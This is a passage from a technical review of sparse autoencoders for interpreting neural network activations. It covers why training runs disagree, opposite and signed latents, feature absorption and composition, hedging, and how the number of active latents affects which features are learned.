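| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| | + penalty | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
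| | + five steps | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

The synthetic comparison between TopK and AbsTopK favors AbsTopK because the true codes came from a normal distribution, so about half of the nonzero coefficients were negative. A nonnegative SAE needs two atoms for each signed one, or 8,192 in total, but the TopK model had only 4,096. TopK's poor scores therefore don't show how it performs when the true codes are nonnegative, a case Nelson and colleagues did not test.

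Real activations give a fairer comparison. AbsTopK increased code overlap on Pythia from 0.398 to 0.631 but made almost no difference on DINOv2, and its reconstruction was slightly worse on both. Every nonnegative k-sparse code is also a signed k-sparse code, so the best possible AbsTopK error cannot be higher than that of TopK with the same number of atoms. The worse reconstruction must therefore come from the encoder or from training.

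The penalty brought both real dictionaries closer to the isometry condition, but its effect on the codes was mixed. On Pythia it reduced the overlap between the encoders' codes and increased the overlap with matching pursuit. On DINOv2 it increased both overlaps.

Runs that learned similar atoms did not always produce similar codes. With independent synthetic atoms, two AbsTopK runs had an atom similarity of 0.935, but only about half of the latents active in either run were active in both. On the real models, TopK had nearly the same atom similarity for Pythia and DINOv2, but its code overlap was 0.398 on one and 0.519 on the other.

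More stable SAEs were not more useful either. In standard tests on Pythia, all four models were within 0.3 percentage points of each other at detecting known concepts. AbsTopK, which had the highest code overlap, scored lowest at disrupting one concept without affecting others.

### Why runs disagree

Runs can disagree because several solutions tie for best, because training is imperfect, or because their encoders fail to compute the best codes. Each cause would need a different remedy.

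Encoder error is the easiest to isolate on synthetic data. In the AbsTopK test with independent atoms, replacing the encoder with matching pursuit raised code overlap from 0.487 to 0.914 without changing the dictionaries. Training with a five-step encoder then raised it to 0.997. The one-layer encoder therefore caused most of the disagreement.

On real activations, matching pursuit agreed less across runs than the encoders did. This doesn't show that the encoders found better codes, because matching pursuit is greedy and can miss the sparsest code, and small differences between dictionaries can change its choices. Two encoders can also agree because they make the same error. In the earlier example with three atoms 120 degrees apart, two runs with W = Dᵀ would agree perfectly on the code (1, 1, 0), but both would halve its coefficients.

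Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to imperfect optimization, since the SAE loss is not convex and has many local optima. Longer training increased agreement in their experiments. Gerasimov and colleagues varied training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable latents fell at first, then leveled off at about 8%. Undertraining can't easily explain the remaining 8%, but it could be because runs get stuck at different local optima or because there are several equally good solutions.

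Nelson and colleagues also suspect optimization, because the five-step encoder had the lowest error on real activations but the least agreement. That result makes a weak encoder an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. But a more flexible model might also have more solutions of nearly equal quality, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionaries may have been too small.

The size of the dictionary can allow different solutions to fit equally well. When Song and colleagues fitted 160 latents to data with 80 true features, the learned atoms matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The first score counts only the 80 best-matching latents, while the second includes the 80 spare ones, which the data do not determine. With 80 latents for 800 features, the scores were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60, because each run could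 represent only some of the features.

Ties also arise when many atoms lie in a small subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues generated 32-dimensional data from 80 generic atoms and 20 atoms that all lay in one plane, with k = 8 atoms active at a time. The generic atoms reappeared in nearly every run, but the atoms in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, so the dictionary has a null vector with at most three nonzero entries, and neither signed nor nonnegative codes are unique at k = 8.

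They propose that the same thing happens in GPT-2, where the unstable atoms of different runs span similar subspaces. The comparison with the plane is loose, because the effective dimension of the unstable atoms was 59% to 65% of d, or more than 450 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable atoms. Generic atoms in a subspace that large would still satisfy the spark condition at k = 64, which concerns only 128 atoms at a time. The explanation works only if the unstable atoms are crowded into much smaller groups within the subspace, or if the ties are approximate.

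Another experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues is evidence that dictionaries with noticeably different atoms can fit about equally well. They collected atoms from many runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE but had far fewer unstable latents. Reconstruction error therefore gives little reason to prefer one such dictionary over another.

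## Opposite latents and signed variables

An SAE with nonnegative codes needs either two opposite atoms or a shifted origin to represent a variable that takes both signs. The better choice depends largely on how often the variable is zero.

### Three codes for one variable

Suppose a variable s is 0 on 90% of inputs, 1 on 5% and −1 on 5%, and contributes s·d to the activation, where d has unit length. If nothing else varies, each of these codes is exact:

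| Code | b | Atoms | Codes for s = −1, 0, 1 | Inputs with an active latent | Average L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 0 | d and −d | (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) | 10% | 0.1 |
| Shifted origin | −d | d | 0, 1, 2 | 95% | 1 |
| Signed latent | 0 | d | −1, 0, 1 | 10% | 0.1 |

A pair of opposite latents splits the code of a signed latent into its positive and negative parts, so the pair is as sparse as the signed latent but uses one more atom.

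Among nonnegative codes, sparsity selects the pair. Let the origin be βd, with β between −1 and 1. With unit-length atoms, the L1 cost of an exact code is at least the distance from the origin to the data point, which averages

0.9|β| + 0.05(1 − β) + 0.05(1 + β) = 0.1 + 0.9|β|.

This is lowest at β = 0, where an exact fit needs atoms in both directions. The number of active latents is also lowest there, because any other origin requires an active latent on the 90% of inputs where s is 0.

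The L1 penalty and the number of active latents can rank the two codes differently when s is rarely zero. If s is 0 on 10% of inputs, +1 on 45% and −1 on 45%, the pair has the lower mean L1 penalty (0.9 against 1), but it is active on 90% of inputs and the shifted latent on only 55%. The pair is active on fewer inputs than the shifted latent only when s is zero on more than a third of them. TopK with k = 1 allows both codes. In a larger model, the shifted latent would take one of the k places on almost every input, while the pair would use one more dictionary atom.

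### One signed variable or two features

An antipodal pair in a fitted dictionary might represent the two halves of one variable or two separate features. To see why the activations cannot settle this, define u = max(s, 0) and v = max(−s, 0). Then

s·d = u·d + v·(−d).

A network with one signed variable along d therefore produces the same activation on every input as a network with two nonnegative features, u along d and v along −d, that are never active together. Conversely, any two such features define a signed variable s = u − v, from which we can recover both. The activations match whatever other features are present, so no method that uses only the activations can distinguish the two cases, even with unlimited data. Whether an SAE learns a pair or a signed latent depends on which codes it allows.

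The argument requires the directions to be exactly opposite. If their cosine similarity is −0.95, the two features span a plane, and a single signed atom along d leaves about 10% of the squared length of v's contribution unexplained. The features must also be mutually exclusive. If u and v are both 1, their contributions cancel and the activation is the same as when both are absent. Because the activation depends only on the difference u − v, neither code can recover the two features in that case.

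Networks can store unrelated features in this way. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress sparse, independent features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. Some pairs of features shared one dimension and pointed in opposite directions.

Storing two features in opposite directions can be efficient. Suppose two independent features u and v, which need not have opposite meanings, are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network has one dimension for both. It can store h = u − v and read the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This fails only when both are active, so the average squared error is 2p². Storing only u and replacing v by its mean gives an error of p(1 − p). Opposite storage is therefore better whenever p is below 1/3. At p = 0.01, its error is 0.0002, compared with 0.0099 for storing only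 u.

Such pairs can also mislead evaluations that ignore the sign of an atom. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested SAEs on a toy model with known features, some stored in opposite directions. One learned atom matched two true features almost perfectly in absolute cosine similarity. Its latent was active every time one of them occurred but never for the other, whose cosine similarity with the atom was −0.9998. Across two SAEs, some features counted as recovered even though their latents had no causal effect, and five antipodal pairs of this kind accounted for all of them. When codes are nonnegative, a feature should count as recovered only if the atom has the right sign.

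### How common the pairs are

The best measurements of antipodal pairs in trained SAEs come from Sun and colleagues. They gave each latent i an antipodality score,

max over j ≠ i of cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)·cos(dᵢ, dⱼ),

where wᵢ is the latent's row of encoder weights and dᵢ its atom. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Two near-copies of the same latent would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found scores close to 1 only where both cosines were close to −1.

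The score rose strongly with how often a latent was active, and most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend was the same for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. This suggests that antipodal pairs are typical of dense latents but not of the rarely active ones that make up most of a dictionary. However, the score doesn't count pairs, and a high threshold could miss opposite features whose atoms are only roughly opposite.

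Zhu and colleagues argue that nonnegative SAEs need opposite atoms, but they do not count how many occur in trained dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues nevertheless cite them for the finding that trained dictionaries often contain such atoms.

Some of the dense pairs seem to divide a single axis. In Gemma 2 2B, one pair reconstructs most of the first principal component of the activations, and the combined activation of another correlates strongly with the model's uncertainty about the next token. A third pair fits this pattern less clearly, because one latent responds to words that carry much of a sentence's meaning, while the other responds to both proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in".

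Dorrell also reports, crediting Sun and colleagues, that the dense pairs disappear when the SAE allows negative codes. We would expect this if nonnegativity causes the split. Because of the equivalence above, the result doesn't show that the network represents each pair as one variable.

### SAEs with signed latents

Zhu and colleagues consider the split a defect. They argue that many concepts lie on an axis with two ends, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment, and that a nonnegative SAE must either split the axis into two latents or lose one end. Their AbsTopK keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. In sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", one AbsTopK latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

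They trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, with k at about a tenth of the activation's dimension. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. Nelson and colleagues later used AbsTopK in their own SAE, partly because it makes the model more expressive without adding parameters.

Zhu and colleagues also ran six benchmark tasks on two layers of each model. They describe AbsTopK as better on the entire suite, but it scored highest in 40 of the 48 comparisons and tied for first in one. It was most consistent on the two tasks that remove selected latents, coming first in all eight layers. One of these tests whether removing latents stops a classifier from using gender as a shortcut for profession, and the average score on it rose from about 0.19 with TopK to 0.25 with AbsTopK. Signed latents have a built-in advantage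 on removal tasks, because removing one eliminates both ends of an axis, while removing one latent of an antipodal pair leaves the other end in place.

A separate experiment steered the two larger models toward safer behavior. HarmBench measures safety on harmful requests, MMLU measures general knowledge, and higher scores are better on both. Difference-in-means is again the supervised baseline.

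| Model and layer | Test | No steering | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
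| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

AbsTopK was better than both nonnegative SAEs in every row. Its lead in safety was at most 2.2 points, and the table has no error bars. On Gemma it also preserved 2.2 to 2.5 points more of the MMLU score. But steering doesn't require a signed encoder. Zhu and colleagues steer by setting a latent to a constant, which can be negative even with a nonnegative SAE, and a negative constant subtracts the atom. So any real advantage must come from AbsTopK having learned better atoms, and the experiment doesn't show whether those atoms represent two-ended concepts.

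In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) tested whether signed latents allow a smaller dictionary. If a fraction q of features form antipodal pairs, a signed SAE needs 1 − q/2 times as many latents as a nonnegative one. They compared a signed SAE of 16,384 latents with a nonnegative one of 32,768 at three sites in each of the language models Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With 64 latents active on average, the fraction of variance explained by the signed SAE was between 0.008 lower and 0.022 higher than that explained by the nonnegative one.

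A large share of the nonnegative SAE's latents were dead, so this result doesn't establish that many features come in pairs. At one site in SmolLM3-3B, with about 121 active latents, 83.5% were dead. That left about 5,400 working latents, while the signed SAE had more than 16,000 despite its smaller dictionary. The comparison shows that this signed design trains well, but not how many nonnegative latents a signed one replaces.

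### Reasons to keep latents one-sided

Across Wieciech and colleagues' settings, 3.9% to 76.7% of signed latents took each sign on at least 32 tokens. They caution that this measures how the SAE uses its capacity, not how many features are opposites. In a blinded audit comparing the two sides of latents, they rarely found a nameable opposition, either in their own SAE or in the others they tested.

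If networks store unrelated features in opposite directions, as in the toy models, we would expect opposite latents to rarely have opposite meanings. Suppose French text moves an activation along d and computer code moves it along −d. An antipodal pair gives each its own latent, which a researcher can describe and test separately. A signed latent would combine them as "French when positive, code when negative", and a description based on its largest absolute activations might mention only the more common one.

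Two concepts with opposite meanings may still have different causes and frequencies. A model might detect praise and insults through different cues, and one might be ten times as common as the other. A nonnegative SAE can give each latent its own threshold, and can adjust the two atoms separately if they are not exactly opposite. Wieciech and colleagues found that letting a signed latent scale its positive and negative activations differently made almost no difference to reconstruction. That result concerns scale, not whether the two sides should share a direction.

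A one-sided latent is also easier to interpret, since zero means the feature is absent and a larger value means more of it. This suits features such as "the text is in French", but it works less well for a token's position relative to the middle of a sentence, where zero is one position among many and the values on either side belong to the same scale. A reasonable default is therefore to keep sparse latents one-sided and to examine dense antipodal pairs as possible signed variables.

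### When one latent is optimal

Even when all values lie on one side of zero, the best nonnegative code may use two opposite latents. Dorrell and colleagues studied this problem to explain the retina, where ON cells respond to increases in light and OFF cells to decreases. Their model represents a single variable I by nonnegative latents, from which a linear decoder with a bias must recover I exactly. It minimizes

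average of ‖z‖² + λ‖w‖²,

where w contains the decoder weights. There is no restriction on how the latents depend on I.

Suppose the smallest value of I is 0 and occurs with probability p. Let M₁ be the mean of I and M₂ the mean of I². A single latent z = αI needs the decoder weight 1/α, so the loss is α²M₂ + λ/α². Its minimum over α is 2√(λM₂).

Now move the origin up by a small amount t. An ON latent codes how far I is above t, and an OFF latent codes how far it is below. If t is smaller than every other value in the dataset, the OFF latent is active only when I = 0. The mean squares of the two distances are approximately M₂ − 2tM₁ and pt², and with the best scale for each latent the loss becomes

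2√λ·[√(M₂ − 2tM₁) + t√p] ≈ 2√λ·[√M₂ + t(√p − M₁/√M₂)].

Splitting the variable raises the loss if √p is greater than M₁/√M₂. The single latent is therefore optimal when

P(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩²/⟨I²⟩,

where ⟨ ⟩ denotes an average. This derivation considers only a small change, but the problem is convex in the similarity matrix of the codes, so with enough latents a local optimum is also global. The threshold does not depend on λ.

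If the nonzero values have mean m₁ and mean square m₂, the condition becomes p/(1 − p) > m₁²/m₂. For values uniform on [0, 1], m₁²/m₂ = (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4, so a single latent is optimal when p is above 3/7, or about 43%. For exponentially distributed values, the ratio is 1/2 and the threshold falls to 1/3. The ratio is at most 1, so a single latent is always optimal for a variable that takes its minimum value more than half the time.

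The result holds for any finite dataset of one variable if 0 in the formula stands for the variable's minimum. It also holds for the uniform case with unlimited data, because values between 0 and t add only a term of order t³ to the OFF latent's mean square. If the minimum of a continuous variable occurs only once in a large dataset, p is close to zero and the pair is nearly always better. The formula also assumes that we chose the sign with the lower energy, so a single latent should code the absence of an on-off variable that is usually 1.

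The formula requires a minimum of 0, so we first add 1 to the variable s from the beginning of this section, whose minimum is −1. Without this shift, the mean of 0 would make the right-hand side 0, and the formula would seem to favor a single latent. The shifted variable has M₁ = 1 and M₂ = 1.1, and it takes its minimum value with probability 0.05, far below the threshold of 0.91. The best pair has a loss of 4√(0.05λ), about 43% of the single latent's 2√(1.1λ).

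The threshold also depends on the penalty. Dorrell solved the same one-variable problem with an SAE's L1 penalty and unit-length atoms, in the limit of small λ. The best origin is then the median. If more than half of the values are at one end of the range, the median is at that end and one latent is enough. The comparison below assumes an exact fit and a variable that is at its lower end more often than its upper end.

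| Penalty | Condition for a single latent | Zero with probability p, otherwise uniform on [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Squared activity and decoder weights | P(minimum) > ⟨I⟩²/⟨I²⟩, with I measured from its minimum | p > 3/7 |
| L1, small λ | P(minimum) > 1/2 | p > 1/2 |
| Number of active latents | The minimum is the most common value | any p > 0 |

Dorrell shows that, under the L1 penalty, a variable with a separate cluster of very large values doesn't need a third latent for that cluster, because latents with the same atom can exchange activity without changing the loss. In a simulation with ten latents, only two became active. A ReLU encoder can compute the optimal code in this one-dimensional case, so the result applies to ReLU SAEs as well as to ideal sparse coding.

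Since the origin is the median, each latent of a pair is active on at most half of the inputs. Dorrell notes that this agrees with Sun and colleagues' observation that dense latents are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. The agreement is suggestive, but SAEs learn many latents together, and interactions among the latents could move both the origin and the threshold.

### Interventions on each direction

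All three criteria assign two latents to s whether it is one variable or two features, so choosing between these descriptions requires evidence about how the network computes and uses the two directions. One test is to remove the activation's component along d, measured from b, and then add either td or −td. If later layers use d and −d as one scale, the two interventions should have opposite effects on the same behavior. If d and −d are separate features, the interventions might affect different behaviors, such as the language of the text and its formatting.

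The interventions should be about as large as the values that occur in the data. A smooth network responds almost linearly to a very small change, so −td would reverse the effect of td even for unrelated features. A very large change, or one in a direction that never occurs naturally, may show only how the network responds to unfamiliar activations. Researchers should also report the results for both directions. Shafran and colleagues steered with d and −d but kept the better result, so we can't tell from their scores which of the two descriptions is right.

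Sun and colleagues tested both latents in dense antipodal pairs in Gemma 2 2B. For each pair, they removed the two latents' subspace from the activation and added one of their atoms at twice the strength it had reached earlier in the text. A language model then classified the continuation as closer to the passages that had activated the first latent or to those that had activated the second. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in classification were in the intended direction.

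The meaning of each side depended on the text. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. For the pairs that steered best, the judge found 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when it compared them with passages from the same document, but 53% to 80% when the passages came from other documents. Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions may track which topic is active. Each pair would then act as a switch between topics that vary by document, rather than as a fixed semantic axis or two features with stable descriptions.

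Wieciech and colleagues report that they could move the model's behavior in both directions by changing the sign of one signed latent, but not by using pairs of "opposite" nonnegative latents. The two methods would have been identical if the paired atoms were exactly opposite and applied with equal strength, so the pairs were presumably only approximately opposite. Combined with their audit, this suggests that a direction can have reversible effects even when a person cannot name two opposite concepts at its ends.

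A second kind of evidence is how the model computes the two directions. If removing one attention head or group of neurons eliminates variation on both sides, a single signed variable is the simpler description. If different components produce each side, and removing those for one side leaves the other unchanged, two features are more plausible. This test isn't decisive either, since two ReLU neurons with opposite output weights can jointly compute one signed quantity. The case for a signed variable is strongest when both sides have a common source and later layers use them as a single scale.

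## Features that occur together and composed latents

Sparsity can favor merging features that occur together. This problem differs from that of signed variables, whose two halves never occur together. Suppose one feature represents words that start with S and another represents the word *short*. The second never occurs without the first, so we call the first the parent and the second the child.

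### The reverse shear

Let latent 1 code the parent and latent 2 the child, with b = 0. For some ε > 0, make the change

z₁′ = z₁ − εz₂ and d₂′ = d₂ + εd₁.

This is the inverse of the upward shear, and it also leaves DZ unchanged. The new codes are nonnegative only if z₁ ≥ εz₂ on every input, so latent 1 must be active whenever latent 2 is.

If the atoms are orthogonal and have unit length, and each feature is either 0 or 1, we can set ε = 1. After we rescale the new atom to unit length, the codes are:

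| Activation | Separate atoms d₁ and d₂ | Composed atoms d₁ and (d₁ + d₂)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| d₁ + d₂ | (1, 1) | (0, √2) |

Both factorizations are exact. On the second activation, the composed factorization has one active latent instead of two, and its L1 norm is √2 ≈ 1.41 instead of 2. Smaller shears also reduce the L1 penalty. For each unit of the child, latent 1 falls by ε, while the rescaled coefficient of latent 2 rises from 1 to √(1 + ε²), an increase of less than ε, so the penalty falls steadily as ε grows. A one-layer encoder can compute the composed code exactly, using the weights d₁ − d₂ for the first latent and √2·d₂ for the second.

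Here the L1 penalty has a single best solution with two atoms, the composed one, so this is not a tie between factorizations that a further criterion could break. On both activations, the composed code's L1 norm equals the length of the activation, which is the minimum for unit-length atoms. Any dictionary that reaches this minimum on both must contain the same two directions. Every run that reached the optimum would therefore produce the same dictionary, in which no latent represents the child alone and the parent's latent is off whenever the child is present.

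Minimizing volume gives the same result. With one activation of each kind, the original latents' activations sum to 2 and 1, so the rescaled atoms are 2d₁ and d₂ and the determinant is 4. The composed latents' activations each sum to 1, and the determinant is 1. The composed codes, unlike the original ones, are also sufficiently scattered, so this solution is unique. In general, if the child is present in a fraction r of the parent's occurrences, composing them multiplies the determinant by (1 − r)².

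The coefficients don't have to be equal. If we delete the activation (−1, 2) from the first worked example, the remaining codes are (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Latent 1 is always at least half as large as latent 2, so ε can be ½. The second atom becomes (0, 1.5) and the codes become (1, 0), (1.5, 1) and (0, 2), which have four active entries instead of five.

### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports this pattern in trained SAEs and calls it feature absorption. Its toy model had four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all of them. When one of the rarer features (the child) could occur only with the common one (the parent), the SAE learned the reverse shear with ε = 1. The parent's latent turned off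 whenever the child was present, and the child's atom became the sum of both features. The two independent features were unaffected.

They also prove that the L1 penalty falls as absorption increases. In their proof, the composed atom keeps its length of √2, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1. With unit-length atoms, the penalty still falls, but by less.

The absorption was only partial in two further experiments, one where the parent's magnitude varied between inputs and another where the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time.

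| Experiment | True parent and child | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent varies | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 and 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 and 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child sometimes alone | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 and 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

These values match reverse shears with ε ≈ 0.78 and ε ≈ 0.33. For ε = 0.78, the parent's latent should be 1 − 0.78 = 0.22 and the child's should be √(1 + 0.78²) ≈ 1.27.

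The second experiment is surprising, because an exact fit allows no reverse shear if the child ever occurs alone. The SAE had a squared error of about 0.1 on those inputs. The L1 penalty can't easily explain this. With the coefficient that Chanin and colleagues give for their main experiment, 0.00003, the shear lowers the penalty by less than 0.00001 per occurrence of the child and adds an error of about 0.005, so training had probably not reached the optimum.

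Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty. They also trained a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 on 12 features. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15% of all inputs. An average of 2.14 features were present per input, more than k allows. Absorption reduces the average number of active latents to 1.9, so the SAE can reconstruct all the features present.

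To look for absorption in language models, they used the first letters of words, where the hierarchy is true by definition. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to read the first letter from the activations, and compared it with the SAE latents. In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, a latent for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short", where a latent specific to that word activated instead. The "short" latent's atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but the latent activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. This effect disappeared when they first removed the S direction from the latent's atom.

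They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure is conservative because it counts only cases where the main latents don't activate at all and a single other latent dominates. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extends the measure to partial absorption and to several absorbing latents.

A parent can also lose its latent. If every occurrence of the parent comes with one of several mutually exclusive children, a reverse shear with each child reduces the parent's latent to zero everywhere. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for uppercase L and lowercase l in another Gemma Scope SAE. Every L is one or the other, so a general latent for L would be zero everywhere. This is called feature splitting, and it is often less of a problem than absorption because a person can easily identify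 the pieces.

### Combinations of independent features

An SAE can combine two features even when neither implies the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. An SAE can represent these with six latents, two of which are active on each colored shape. If it instead has nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one is active at a time. When the original directions are orthogonal and have unit length, this again reduces the L1 norm from 2 to √2.

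The reverse shear does not cover this case, because blue also occurs without square. The SAE has to add atoms, and the number needed grows quickly. Two groups of 100 values need 200 latents if each value has its own, but 10,000 if each combination does. If two independent features are each present on 1% of inputs, a latent for their combination would be active on only one input in 10,000. An SAE therefore gains most by using spare latents for common combinations, and larger SAEs have more latents to spare.

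In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024), Evan Anders and colleagues modified the toy models of Elhage and colleagues so that the data consisted of sets of composed features. They used only two hidden dimensions so that they could plot the results. They describe a concern that the sparsity penalty may lead SAEs to learn common combinations instead of the underlying features.

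### Decomposing one SAE with another

If an atom is a sum of simpler directions, a second SAE might separate them. Leask and colleagues trained such a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, of which about four were active for each atom, and it explained 55% of the variance.

Many of the decompositions make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby included a part for words starting with R. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the description of the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

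We would expect absorption to produce the first-letter parts, since many specific latents would contain the same parent direction. A meta-SAE can find a direction that many atoms share, but it has much less evidence about what is unique to each atom. For example, the atoms d₁ and (d₁ + d₂)/√2 alone do not identify d₂. The meta-SAE is also a sparse factorization with nonnegative codes, so it has the same ambiguities as an ordinary SAE. The parts it finds depend on its size and may not be the ones the network uses.

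The meta-latents resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's atoms with their nearest counterparts from small SAEs and retrained the encoder, the variance explained fell only slightly. This suggests that large SAEs partly recombine what small ones already represent.

But large SAEs also learn new features. Leask and colleagues added latents from an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768, and the 657 with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size that works best for the task.

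### Hedging when latents are scarce

A smaller dictionary leaves less room for absorption and composition. But Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features to reduce its reconstruction error.

The simplest case has two orthogonal unit-length features, f₁ and f₂, and one latent. Suppose the latent is 1 when f₁ is present and 0 otherwise. The least-squares atom is the average activation when f₁ is present minus the average when it is absent, or

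d = f₁ + [P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | no f₁)]·f₂,

and the best bias is b = P(f₂ | no f₁)·f₂. This prediction agrees well with what they found in trained SAEs:

| Relation between features | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ given no f₁) | Predicted atom | Learned atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | f₁ | f₁, with b ≈ 0.2f₂ |
| f₂ implies f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ + 0.2f₂ | f₂ component about ¼ of the f₁ component |
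| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | f₁ + 0.1f₂ | Mixed with a weak L1 penalty, f₁ with a strong one |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | f₁ − 0.1f₂ | Negative f₂ component |

In the second row, the learned component is a little larger than predicted because the encoder also responds to f₂. If the encoder and decoder share weights and b = 0, the best ratio is 0.24.

Hedging changes DZ to reduce the error from a feature that has no latent, whereas a shear makes the codes sparser without changing DZ. A stronger sparsity penalty therefore helps against hedging only where mixing would make the latent active more often. In the second row, mixing would not make the latent active more often, because f₂ never occurs without f₁.

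One study measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train both the enlarged SAE and the original. If an old atom contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the atom should lose that part. The hedging score is how far the old atoms move within the space spanned by the new atoms, minus the movement expected for random directions. Among SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below, but no SAE scored zero.

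They argue that absorption cannot affect this score because absorption leaves the parent's atom unchanged. That is true if the new latent represents a child. If the new latent represents a parent, existing child latents could lose the part of the parent's direction they had absorbed, and the score would count this as hedging. Sparsity discourages such a change, so the effect may be small.

One case looked like real hedging. When a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192 latents, the new latent responded to CSS files linked in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used for linking several kinds of files.

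### Too few active latents

An SAE can have enough latents and still mix features if it can't use enough of them at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on five orthogonal features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. With k = 2, the SAE recovered all five. With k = 1.8 (BatchTopK allows fractional averages), an SAE initialized at the correct dictionary moved away from it. One feature was correlated with the other four, and their atoms each gained a component along its direction, with the same sign as the correlation. Without the correlation, they saw no mixing.

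In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, an SAE with k = 5 reached a squared error of 2.73. The true dictionary, also limited to five active latents, had an error of 4.88. So a wrong dictionary again scores better on the objective, this time because of its lower reconstruction error. A researcher who compares SAEs by their error at a fixed sparsity could therefore reject the correct one.

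They prove that this preference exists for two features and two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. In their numerical example, feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%. Tilting the first atom toward the second feature lowers the expected error from 0.4 to 0.154. But feature 2 never occurs alone in this example, so it is also a case of absorption, and the composed atoms d₁ and (d₁ + d₂)/√2 would reduce the error to zero.

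A better example has two independent features, each present half the time. With their formula, the best-known separate atoms give an error of 0.25, and tilting the first atom to be proportional to 0.8f₁ + 0.2f₂ lowers it to about 0.15. The theorem therefore doesn't require correlation. The experiments probably differ because their SAEs have a bias, which can represent the average contribution of an uncorrelated feature.

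Setting k too high also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct. An SAE that started training at k = 20 and moved down to the correct value of 11 learned the right features, but one that started at k = 2 and moved up did not fully recover.

The right k for a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. Mixed atoms share components, so this average should be lowest near the right k, as it was in the toy models. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply when k fell below about 200, and simple classifiers that use a few latents also worked best around that value. Some curves are nearly flat over a wide range, so the proxy is better at detecting a k that is too low than at finding the best one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents.

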